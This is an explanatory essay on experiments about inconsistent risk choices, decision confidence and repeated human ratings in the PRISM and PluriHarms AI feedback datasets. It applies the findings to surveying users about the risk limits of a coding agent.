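Every outcome was an amount of money to spend each year from the age of 65. The experimenters asked participants to imagine that they had no other income, that there was no inflation and that the government paid for their medical insurance. The options were investment plans in which a risky start at 35 could turn out well or badly, with another choice between safe and risky at 50. To keep the arithmetic easy, the experimenters used only chances of 50% and 25%.

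In one pair of questions, participants compared the same two plans twice. The first time, they saw each plan in stages. The plans below use one of the sets of amounts.

| | If the first draw goes well (50%) | If it goes badly (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | $150,000 for certain | An even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 |
| Riskier plan | An even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 | An even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 |

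The other question multiplied the chances out and showed a single draw.

| | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Riskier plan | 25% | – | 50% | 25% |

In both versions, the difference in expected utility between the safer and the riskier plan is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(150{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{4}u(225{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{4}u(108{,}000)$$

so someone who follows the theory picks the same plan both times. This principle is called the reduction of compound lotteries. Yet 25% of participants chose one of the two plans when they saw the stages, while 43% chose that same plan when they saw a single draw. At least 18% must therefore have given conflicting answers to this pair.

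A coding-agent survey could include a similar pair of questions. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a year, a 1-in-a-million risk per task is almost exactly a 1-in-1,000 risk per year. A user who accepts one and refuses the other gives the developer conflicting instructions.

The experimenters presented the plans in seven ways and used six principles, each of which requires the same answer to two of these presentations. The six principles amount to expected utility theory when combined with two technical assumptions and transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The experimenters split the independence axiom into these smaller parts so that people could see the point of each one without an explanation, which might have sounded like a recommendation.

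### What happens after a conflict

Suppose a participant, Lena, chose the riskier plan when she saw the stages and the safer one when she saw a single draw. After she answered all the questions, the computer took her through these steps.

1. It showed her both choices on one screen and pointed out that she had chosen differently.
2. It asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same.
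3. If Lena thought different choices made sense, it asked her why, and her answers stood.
4. If she thought they should be the same, it asked which choice better represented her preference. She could pick the riskier plan for both or the safer plan for both. She could also change her mind and keep the two answers as they were, or swap both.
5. If she changed anything, it showed her the new choices, asked her to confirm them and then asked why she had made the change.

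When someone's choices formed a cycle, the computer asked them to rank the options involved, but they could tick a box to decline. To avoid suggesting that cycles were wrong, the experimenters had told everyone beforehand about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. More than half the participants said they could imagine feeling that way.

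Each participant went through all their conflicts, then all their cycles, and then both again, since a revision can create a new conflict elsewhere.

### Fewer conflicts, with one exception

The figures below show conflicting answers as a percentage of those possible.

| Presentations that should get the same answer | First visit, before revising | First visit, after | Second visit, before revising | Second visit, after |
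|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble in stages, or as a single draw | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| A plan built step by step, or compared with another whole plan | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| A whole plan, or only the gamble it leads to | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| A later choice on its own, or as part of a plan that includes the first choice | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| A choice on its own, or with greyed-out events that did not happen | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
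| A choice made when it arises, or in advance | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| All six | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Cycles fell even more, from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The median participant began with six conflicts and ended with one. A third of participants ended with none, and 15% still had more than five.

By the time people returned for the second visit, over a third of the drop in conflicts had disappeared. Cycles rebounded more. Participants averaged 1.1 cycles at the start, 0.1 after revising, 0.8 when they returned and 0.2 at the end. Memory can't explain the improvement that lasted, because people who saw different amounts on the second visit also showed it. But people seem to have fixed particular answers more than they learned to choose without creating cycles. A developer who helps users resolve their inconsistent answers once shouldn't expect their answers to the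 next survey to be as consistent.

The exception is the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. A different principle, the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, is given as the exception in the paper's introduction, but violations of it fell from 12.9% to 3.8%. To test the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, participants chose between a safe and a risky option at age 50, either without having faced the choice at 35 or as part of a plan in which they had turned down a guaranteed income at 35. Under expected utility theory, the guaranteed income is irrelevant once it is gone. Some people may reasonably disagree, for instance because $72,000 a year feels like a loss to someone who gave up a guaranteed $100,000.

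Benjamin and colleagues tested a model of this kind. It predicts that people take more risk after giving up the guaranteed income, but about as many people took less risk as took more. So either people react to the lost alternative in different ways, or something else causes these conflicts. Similarly, a programmer who turned down a version of a coding agent that asks for approval might want a different risk limit from one whose employer chose the agent, and pointing out the difference might not change either answer.

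### Consistent answers and settled preferences

People who make two of their answers agree may still answer differently next month, or feel no surer. The experiment provides evidence on whether their answers stay the same over time, but hardly any on whether they feel surer.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the noise in people's choices by fitting a model in which each person has one level of risk aversion and every choice includes a random error. The variance of that error fell by about 70% from the start of the first visit to the end of the second. The model counts any departure from a single attitude to risk as an error, so this variance is not a direct measure of how much people's choices varied between visits.

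Choice noise fell much less. Participants gave the same answer on both visits, a few weeks apart, 68.1% of the time before revising and 72.2% after. Random answers would have matched 49.2% of the time. Most people saw different amounts of money on their second visit, so we shouldn't expect perfect agreement. But even among those who saw the same amounts, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

The model's estimates show no systematic change in average risk aversion, but they are imprecise. Even so, the students' choices shifted towards the riskier options by about 0.4 percentage points at each stage of revision. Both can be true because, by the model's estimates, most of the students would take the riskier option if they made no errors, so fewer errors mean riskier choices. For the same reason, more of a developer's users could accept a 1-in-1,000 risk after reconsidering, even if none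 of them had become bolder. This explanation depends on the model being right, though, and students who were already willing to take risks are a poor sample for testing whether reconsidering makes people bolder.

The experimenters didn't measure whether people's imprecision intervals narrowed. Suppose Amara, whose interval includes a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, accepts that risk but refuses 1 in a million per task. When she sees the conflict, she accepts both. Her answers now agree, but she may be no surer about any risk in her interval and could just as easily have refused both. To measure a change in the intervals, the experimenters would have needed price lists with a "not sure" option before and after the revisions.

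The reasons people gave are the nearest substitute. When they left a conflict alone, 57% said the situations were different enough, 25% said some of the options were equally good and 6% said they didn't know which they preferred. Doubt was more common with cycles: in 46% of the 160 cases where people declined to rank the options, they said they didn't know which they preferred, and in 15% they said the options were equally good. Some of these people may have incomplete preferences, but others may just not have made the effort to work out a ranking.

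### Revising to please the experimenter

Participants who see two of their answers side by side may guess that the researcher wants the answers to match. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect. To test for it, the experimenters also showed participants a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed, as a placebo, and asked the same question about whether the choices should be the same. People revised conflicting answers 46.0% of the time, but changed answers that agreed only 1.9% of the time.

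The placebo is good evidence against some explanations and useless against others.

| Why people might revise | Answers that conflict | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| They change something whenever someone asks | Often revise | Often revise |
| They choose afresh, with as much noise as before | Often revise | Often revise |
| They notice a mistake | Often revise | Rarely revise |
| They want to look consistent | Often revise | Rarely revise |

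The result rules out the first two rows as the main explanation, but fits the last two equally well. Someone who wants to please the experimenter by being consistent has no reason to change answers that already agree. When answers conflict, people can infer which one the experimenter might expect, and a placebo without a conflict can't be used to measure how many of them acted on that inference.

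Other details of the design added to the hint. Benjamin and colleagues regret that the screen joined the two conflicting choices with "but", which suggests a mistake, and recommend "and" instead. The options also kept the same letters in both presentations, so people could match the labels without thinking about the plans. Unresolved conflicts came up again in the second round, so people could avoid seeing them twice by revising their choices.

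The exception in the table is better evidence against the objection. Those conflicts appeared with the same wording and matching labels, yet they did not become less common. If people had only wanted to look consistent, they should have removed these conflicts too. They also left more than half of all conflicts unchanged. Neither fact rules out a smaller effect, because people may conform when they have no strong opinion and resist when they do. Participants attributed 0.6% of revisions to what they thought the experimenters wanted, but this is weaker evidence because people who revise to please an experimenter may not admit it.

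Benjamin and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which options that really differ are given the same label, so the screen could show a conflict where none exists. A survey about AI could pair a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per task and point out that the user accepted one and refused the other. The second risk is far larger, so different answers make sense. If many users change their answers to match anyway, the developer should be wary of the other revisions too.

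### Letting people endorse the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) tried to avoid the problem by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before they made any choices. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. Someone who endorsed transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C would get A instead of C if the choice between A and C counted for payment.

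The participants endorsed six standard axioms about 85% of the time. They also saw the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A in the same situation, and endorsed these about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between real lotteries. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it in 30% of cases, about as often as those who had not (24%).

Next, the experimenters showed participants every clash between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In the 468 clashes with standard axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom 13% of the time and changed neither 37% of the time. When the clash was with an opposite rule, they changed their choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

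This is a tougher test than the Cornell placebo, because people saw a conflict in both cases and the screen used the same wording. The result suggests that they weren't just obeying whichever rule they were shown. But Benjamin and colleagues object that the opposite rules were too silly to be real competitors, and that a simple rule can look attractive when nobody mentions reasons to break it.

The results for individual axioms are less encouraging. Participants changed their choices in 78% of clashes with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34% of clashes with the independence axiom. Under the first of these, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick it from A and B. In a further online study of 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31% of clashes, and to fit its opposite in 31% too.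 For this axiom, at least, online revisions are weak evidence of what people think is right. Participants may have been careless, or as willing to follow a bad rule as a good one.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom. People were clearly more willing to revise their choices to follow the standard axiom than its opposite in only two cases, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the first result, with smaller effects. The results for the other four axioms are inconclusive, because so few people endorsed the opposite rules that some comparisons rest on seven or eight clashes. The overall figure of 47% shouldn't be applied to every kind of inconsistency.

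The way researchers present the choices also matters. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the opposite rules and let people revisit all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. The researchers also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. Two of these lotteries paid as follows, depending on a single random draw.

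| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better by any standard based only on the amounts and their probabilities. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing while knowing that the second would have paid €30, and they may want to avoid regretting their choice.

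Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later endorsed the axiom and changed their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person rejected the axiom and kept their choices. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. They tested different axioms from the Cornell experiment and chose lotteries that made regret likely, so their results don't refute Cornell's. But they show that willingness to revise depends partly on which reasons people can see.

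A developer who shows users a conflict between their answers should therefore explain what each answer would mean for the project. The developer should also offer "I'm not sure" alongside the possible revisions, so that users can move on without making up a choice.

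## Whether people understood the question: the dispute over risky and riskless tasks

People can sensibly revise a conflicting answer only if they understood what they were choosing between. Economists have recently argued about how many answers in experiments on risk come from people who didn't understand their options.

### Ten per cent of $25, with and without the risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with sure payments that look like lotteries. In one task, participants saw 100 boxes, of which 10 held $25 and 90 held nothing. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one box drawn at random, giving them a 10% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain.

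The comparison tests prospect theory, a standard explanation of how people value lotteries that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so they pay more than the average payout for an unlikely gain and less for a likely one. The Nottingham participants, for example, valued a 5% chance of £22.50 at about four times its average payout. A mirror has no probabilities to weigh, so anyone who values this one at more or less than $2.50 is mistaken. Yet on average people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the same way as lotteries, and often by as much. Those who were furthest off with mirrors also tended to be furthest from the average payout with lotteries, with correlations above 0.5.

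Oprea concluded that much of what economists explain by attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. If so, a high price for a long shot is weak evidence of how much risk someone wants. A user asked about a coding agent's 1-in-1,000 risk might also be using a rule of thumb for numbers that are hard to judge.

### What the comprehension questions measured

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in a 2025 comment, which Simonsohn described on the blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery with an even chance of $16 or nothing, and four more about its mirror. Each question had only three possible answers, but 75% of participants got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant valued mirrors at or near the amount the mirrors paid, but valued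 lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Banki and colleagues found that 21% of participants also gave answers that make no sense for lotteries or mirrors, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25. In earlier studies, about 3% did. Even among participants without comprehension errors, 12.4% gave such answers, a higher share than in any of the earlier studies examined.

Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose someone names a random amount between $0 and $25 for every mirror. Their answers average $12.50, which is $10 too much for the 10% mirror and $10 too little for the 90% one. If they answer the lotteries the same way, a sample that mixes careful and careless people will also show a correlation between mirror and lottery answers. A developer could have the same problem with a list of yearly risks that rises in equal ratios from 1 in 10,000 to 1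 in 100. Careless answers would centre on 1 in 1,000, which looks like a considered limit.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that Banki et al.'s result depends on using the median. Even among people without comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors departed significantly from the correct amount in every task, in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of individual departures were also in that direction, and valuations of mirrors correlated with valuations of lotteries about as strongly as in the whole sample.

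Both sides can be right about the numbers. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, if 80 value the 10% mirror at $2.50 and 20 answer at random, the median is $2.50 but the average is about $4.50. The median describes the typical person, who makes no mistake, while the average shows that the mistakes are mostly in one direction. We can't infer much about their cause from that, though. Nine in ten random answers would be too high here simply because more of the possible answers are above $2.50 than below it.

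Oprea's other objection is that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people, not to measure what they understood. Participants got feedback, could guess as often as they liked, and had to find the right answer before moving on. The share who made a mistake fell by more than half over the mirror questions, and ended slightly below the share for a question that people could get wrong only through carelessness. Only 46% of the wrong answers about mirrors were ones that someone would give if they mistook the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants gave such an answer to all three questions that could reveal this confusion.

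People who made more errors in these questions showed the prospect-theory pattern more strongly for lotteries as well as mirrors. A general habit of taking shortcuts can explain the result for lotteries, but mistaking a mirror for a lottery can't.

The two sides agree that careless or uncertain answers drift towards the middle of the scale. Oprea attributes this to complexity. Simonsohn calls it measurement error and argues that Oprea's unusually confusing tasks produced far more of it than earlier studies did, so Oprea's results can't show what went wrong in those studies. That is a good objection to Oprea's broader conclusion, but developers may still face the problem, because a survey about tiny risks from an unfamiliar agent may well confuse people as much as Oprea's boxes did.

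Wu ran an experiment with direct choices, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. These simpler questions help to separate the explanations, because random answers would split evenly whatever the odds and so couldn't imitate prospect theory. Data Colada reports that people still gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but that the odds made no difference with riskless mirrors. Only half of people took the 10% lottery, so the fit with prospect theory wasn't perfect.

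### Mistakes and preferences

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same pattern but argues that this supports Kahneman and Tversky's theory. They based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people respond to changes in brightness or temperature. They never claimed that the resulting choices were rational, or that the pattern appears only under risk.

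Wakker traces the misunderstanding partly to the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters for a person's welfare, while economists usually mean the ranking that a person's choices reveal. In Oprea's sense, the claim that lottery choices don't show true preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky already thought. In the usual sense, the claim is wrong, because an attitude to risk still counts as one even if it has the same causes as other judgements.

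This seems right about prospect theory as a description of behaviour. But a developer who sets an agent's risk limit needs the ranking that matters for the user's welfare. If the user arrived at the limit by taking a shortcut with the numbers, an agent that follows it may still do what the user doesn't want.

### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to identify such answers in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and could always work out the best option would choose differently. Besides looking at reconsidered choices, there are other ways to find improvable answers, and they evaluated three: checking what people understood, asking how confident they were, and comparing their choices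 with riskless ones.

In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online chose between options such as a sure $25 and an 80% chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above or $1 below the lottery's average payout, about equally often, so someone who cared only about the average would take it about half the time. In other questions, both chances were divided by five, giving choices such as a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. In the riskless versions, every ticket for an option paid the same amount, but people had to calculate some of the amounts from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

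People took the sure amount about three quarters of the time. When both chances were smaller, they took the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. This common ratio effect also appeared in Nottingham. The researchers wanted to know whether these two patterns came from choices that people could improve.

To check understanding, the researchers had some participants fill in a table before each choice, showing the chance of drawing each ticket and what it would pay. Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The confidence test used people who had not yet filled in the tables for their choices, and counted a rating below 50 as a sign that the choice was improvable. Each test flagged about 11% of the risky choices, but with very different results.

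| | Took the sure amount: flagged choices | Took the sure amount: other choices | Common ratio effect: flagged choices | Common ratio effect: other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the table | 67% | 75% | 8 points | 15 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | 78% | −15 points | 19 points |

Both patterns were stronger among people who understood the options, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to cause them. If low confidence identifies choices people could improve, then people want to be cautious and choose boldly by mistake.

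Comparing risky with riskless choices suggests instead that caution is a mistake, because a similar pattern appeared in riskless choices that contained obvious mistakes. People took the "safe" option in 64% of the riskless tasks that offered a plain sum, compared with 76% of the matching risky tasks. When both amounts needed a calculation, that share fell by 14 points, compared with 17 points for the common ratio effect in the risky tasks. A developer who treated caution as an error would make an agent bolder, while discarding low-confidence answers would make it more cautious.

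### Why the riskless comparison fails

Bernheim and colleagues found that the resemblance came mostly from people who mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. In the version with tables before each choice, participants described 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. They took the "safe" option in 71% of the tasks they misdescribed and in 53% of the other riskless tasks. In another experiment, with displays like Oprea's, prominent reminders that there was no risk reduced "safe" choices in riskless tasks from 60% to 53%, while caution in the risky tasks hardly changed. People who made no comprehension errors in that experiment took the safe option in 81% of risky tasks and 49% of riskless ones.

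Some people may also have distrusted their arithmetic. In another experiment, participants avoided options whose value they had to calculate, even when their own calculations favoured those options. This is a kind of caution about uncertainty, and it doesn't show that caution about real lotteries is a mistake.

These results weaken Oprea's reply in two ways. First, people who made comprehension errors were slightly less cautious in risky tasks than people who didn't, whereas Oprea found that people who made errors showed the prospect-theory pattern more strongly. The question format may explain the difference. Carelessness pushes stated values towards the middle of the scale, which looks like the pattern, but pushes choices towards an even split, which hides it. Second, errors on the practice tables predicted later misunderstandings even though people had received feedback, so getting the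 right answer at the end of training doesn't guarantee that someone will understand the next task.

A coding-agent survey should therefore check understanding next to the question that counts, as well as during practice, though this won't catch every mistake. In the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the tables correctly. In the risky tasks, the check flagged only 25% of the reversals, where someone chose the lottery over the higher sure amount but chose the lower sure amount over the lottery.

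### What people meant by low confidence

In a separate experiment with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked why participants had not been fully confident in their choices. They explained eight possible reasons, each with an example about a man choosing between two social events. In a test of four cases, 83% of participants then correctly classified at least three. Participants rated how much each reason applied to the choices they had been least confident about. The programmer's thoughts below are invented to show what each reason would mean for a coding agent.

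| Reason for doubt | What a programmer might think | Does the person think the choice may be improvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear options | "I may have misread what the agent can do." | Yes |
| A wrongly applied criterion | "By my own rule, I may have picked the wrong setting." | Yes |
| Too little thought about aims | "I haven't worked out what matters most to me here." | Yes |
| A mental shortcut | "I just assumed that a small number was safe." | Yes |
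| More than one reasonable view | "I could put my time first or the project first." | No |
| Unknown feelings | "I don't know how bad losing the project would feel." | No |
| A risky outcome | "The project might be lost anyway." | No |
| A near tie | "The two settings seem about equally good." | No |

A reason from the first four rows came top in 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of riskless ones. A reason from the last four rows came top in 87% of risky choices. The riskiness of the chosen option was the top reason in 50%, and a near tie, more than one reasonable view or unknown feelings was the top reason in another 37%. The 22% and 87% add up to more than 100% because people could rate several reasons equally highly.

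This helps explain why low confidence went with risk-taking. People who take the lottery may end up with nothing, and many seem to have reported this risk as doubt about their choice. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that 50% of people who took the lottery over a sure amount were less than fully confident mainly because their choice was risky. The figure was 26% for those who took the sure amount. Since a sure amount carries no risk, some of them must have misunderstood the reason or misremembered their choice.

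More careful wording helped only partly. In another experiment, 349 people said how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. The share of risky choices with a top reason from the first four rows rose to 38%, but 81% still had a top reason from the last four.

### Doubt about the payout or about the choice

That wording comes from earlier work by Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and others on cognitive uncertainty, another name for low decision confidence. In their studies, participants also had to confirm that the question was about their decision and not about whether they would win the lottery. Enke and Graeber (2026) argue in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* that Bernheim and colleagues misread the most common reason people gave for being unsure. Someone who says they are unsure because they don't know what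 they will get may mean that the unknown payout makes it hard to decide.

Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question to separate the two meanings. The unknown payout was again the top reason in about half of the cases where people had any doubt. In 74% of the cases where it came top and people answered the added question, they said it made them unsure which option they preferred. In the rest, they meant only that they didn't know how much money they would get. In a version with different wording and 100 other people, the 74% rose to 80%.

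They also looked at 948 problems from a large dataset in which people chose between a lottery and a sure amount five times in a row. People changed their answers more often when the lottery's possible payouts varied more, with a correlation of 0.53. They therefore seem to find choices with more varied payouts harder, as Enke and Graeber's interpretation requires.

Their evidence is good enough to reject the idea that most people misread the question. But the added question offered only two answers, and some people may have chosen one of them because it sounds more thoughtful. Even if the answers are taken at face value, unknown payouts alone were the main reason for doubt in about 12% of the cases where there was any. That is enough to distort a survey if the people in those cases mostly choose the risky option.

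The disagreement matters less for a developer than it might seem, because neither side thinks low confidence reliably identifies poor choices. Enke and Graeber illustrate this with two people who report the same doubt. One knows how much they dislike risk but can't work out which option suits them. The other isn't sure how much they dislike risk, but chooses as well as anyone could with that uncertainty. Help with the calculation would improve only the first person's choice. A developer can't tell from a confidence score alone which of them is answering.

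Ranges from a price list are less open to this confusion than confidence scores. In the Nottingham experiment, the lottery was equally risky in every row of the table. Someone who used "not sure" to mean "I don't know what the lottery will pay" would have ticked it even in the rows where the sure amount was very low. But people typically marked a range with definite preferences on both sides. Their ranges could still mix near ties between the two options with doubts about what they wanted.

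### Asking what the doubt is about

Suppose a developer tells users that an agent would save them 200 hours a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of destroying the project. Users then answer the survey question, "How sure are you that the agent should go ahead without asking?" A programmer who answers 60 out of 100 could mean almost any of the eight things in the table above. Three questions would distinguish the most important of these meanings.

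1. "Out of 1,000 projects like yours, about how many would the agent destroy in a year?" The options are 1, 630 and "I don't know". Someone who thinks the risk applies to each of 1,000 tasks should choose 630.
2. "Nobody can know whether your project would be among them. Knowing that, would you let the agent go ahead, make it ask first, or are you not sure which you prefer?"
3. "If you have any doubt about your answer, what is it about?" People tick everything that applies and mark the main reason.

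| Answer to the third question | What it means | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I know which setting I want, but the project might still be lost." | Doubt about the outcome | Treat the choice as firm |
| "The two settings seem about equally good." | Near-indifference | Use either setting |
| "I can't say how much the hours are worth compared with the project." | Uncertainty about values | Keep the answer as "not sure" and let the agent ask |
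| "I don't know enough about how agents fail or how I would recover." | Missing information | Explain, then ask again |
| "I may have misread something or decided too quickly." | Belief that the choice may be poor | Let the person reconsider |

People may not always be able to tell whether they are nearly indifferent or uncertain about values. The developer can check by slightly improving one setting, such as from 200 saved hours to 210. Only someone who found the settings equally good should then clearly prefer the improved one.

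The third question should come immediately after the choice. Enke and Graeber point out that Bernheim and colleagues' participants explained their doubts perhaps 15 to 20 minutes later, after other decisions and a new set of instructions, and may have forgotten those doubts by then. The answer options should also appear in random order, so that people who tick the first one don't all give the same reason.

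The developer can use a riskless question to test whether the new wording works. The question could describe an agent that saves 200 hours a year and is certain to cause 20 hours of repairs, with no chance of losing the project. Anyone who still says the project might be lost has misread either the question or the answer, and the developer shouldn't rely on their other explanations.

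## Repeated ratings in two AI feedback datasets

Developers who train models on human feedback rarely ask raters what they are unsure about. They usually collect one judgement of each output and treat it as the rater's preference, so they can't tell whether the rater would have answered differently an hour later. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once in two public datasets. They concluded that many ratings may not reflect a preference at all.

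These datasets are closer to everyday AI development than lottery experiments, but further from questions about risk. People rated text, or how harmful a request seemed. They didn't choose between lotteries or weigh a stated chance of harm against a benefit. A developer can't work out from a harm rating of 70 what yearly risk someone would accept from a coding agent to save 200 hours. At most, these ratings can show whether people repeat their judgements about AI when nobody reminds them of their earlier answers.

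### What people rated

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), who recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores because it demands more thought than picking a favourite.

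In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. To create the prompts, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand seed requests, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They kept at most two versions of any seed and favoured borderline cases. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions of the same seed that were meant to differ in harm.

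### How often the ratings differed

To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Identical prompts have a similarity score of 1. In PRISM, where some people had typed the same message more than once, the researchers set the threshold for a similar pair at 0.9. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a person's two ratings inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

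| | Similar pairs rated by the same person | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 16.3 points |

Both rates include pairs that people had good reason to rate differently. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The clearest repeats are the 44 of those 65 pairs in which both answers came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many exact repeats received matching scores, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from these 44 pairs.

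They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from an appendix, which lists 43,933 PRISM pairs above the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The appendix doesn't explain why this count is so much larger than 683. But PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to an opening message make six pairs, which gives about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same message. If most of the 43,933 pairs are of this kind, they mainly show that people liked some answers better than others, as Kirk and colleagues expected.

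The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent, but in the other four they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. In their closer analysis of those four pairs, they counted a difference of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. There were 106 such answers, all of which the headline figure of 240 counts as inconsistent. Without them, the rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%. (The main text of the paper defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the reported totals.)

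The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test.

| What both prompts asked about | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to sabotage a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this person responded to the wording instead of the meaning. That may be right, but the person may have misunderstood one of the requests. The wording was technical, and one version presented higher output as the goal, so a reader without training could take it for an ordinary engineering question. Someone who misreads one version can still have a firm opinion about sabotage. As with the coding agent's "1 in 1,000 a year", a researcher would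 have to check what people thought the question meant.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, according to how much they reveal about what someone values. The first goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. The numbers in the table refer to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM.

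| Category | What the rating reflects | Example and scores from one person | Cases | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
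| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The figures of 57% for non-attitudes and 2% for genuine preferences apply only to these 44 cases, not to ratings in general. The researchers selected the cases because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Someone with a genuine preference will usually give similar scores both times, so this selection removed most of the genuine preferences before the sorting began. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each category is among consistent ratings.

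The sorting also depends on a judgement about content. The researchers asked whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about a given exchange. They could not for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of such content as non-attitudes. They regard the strong link between content and category as evidence that the categories capture something real, but much of that link exists because they used the content to choose the category.

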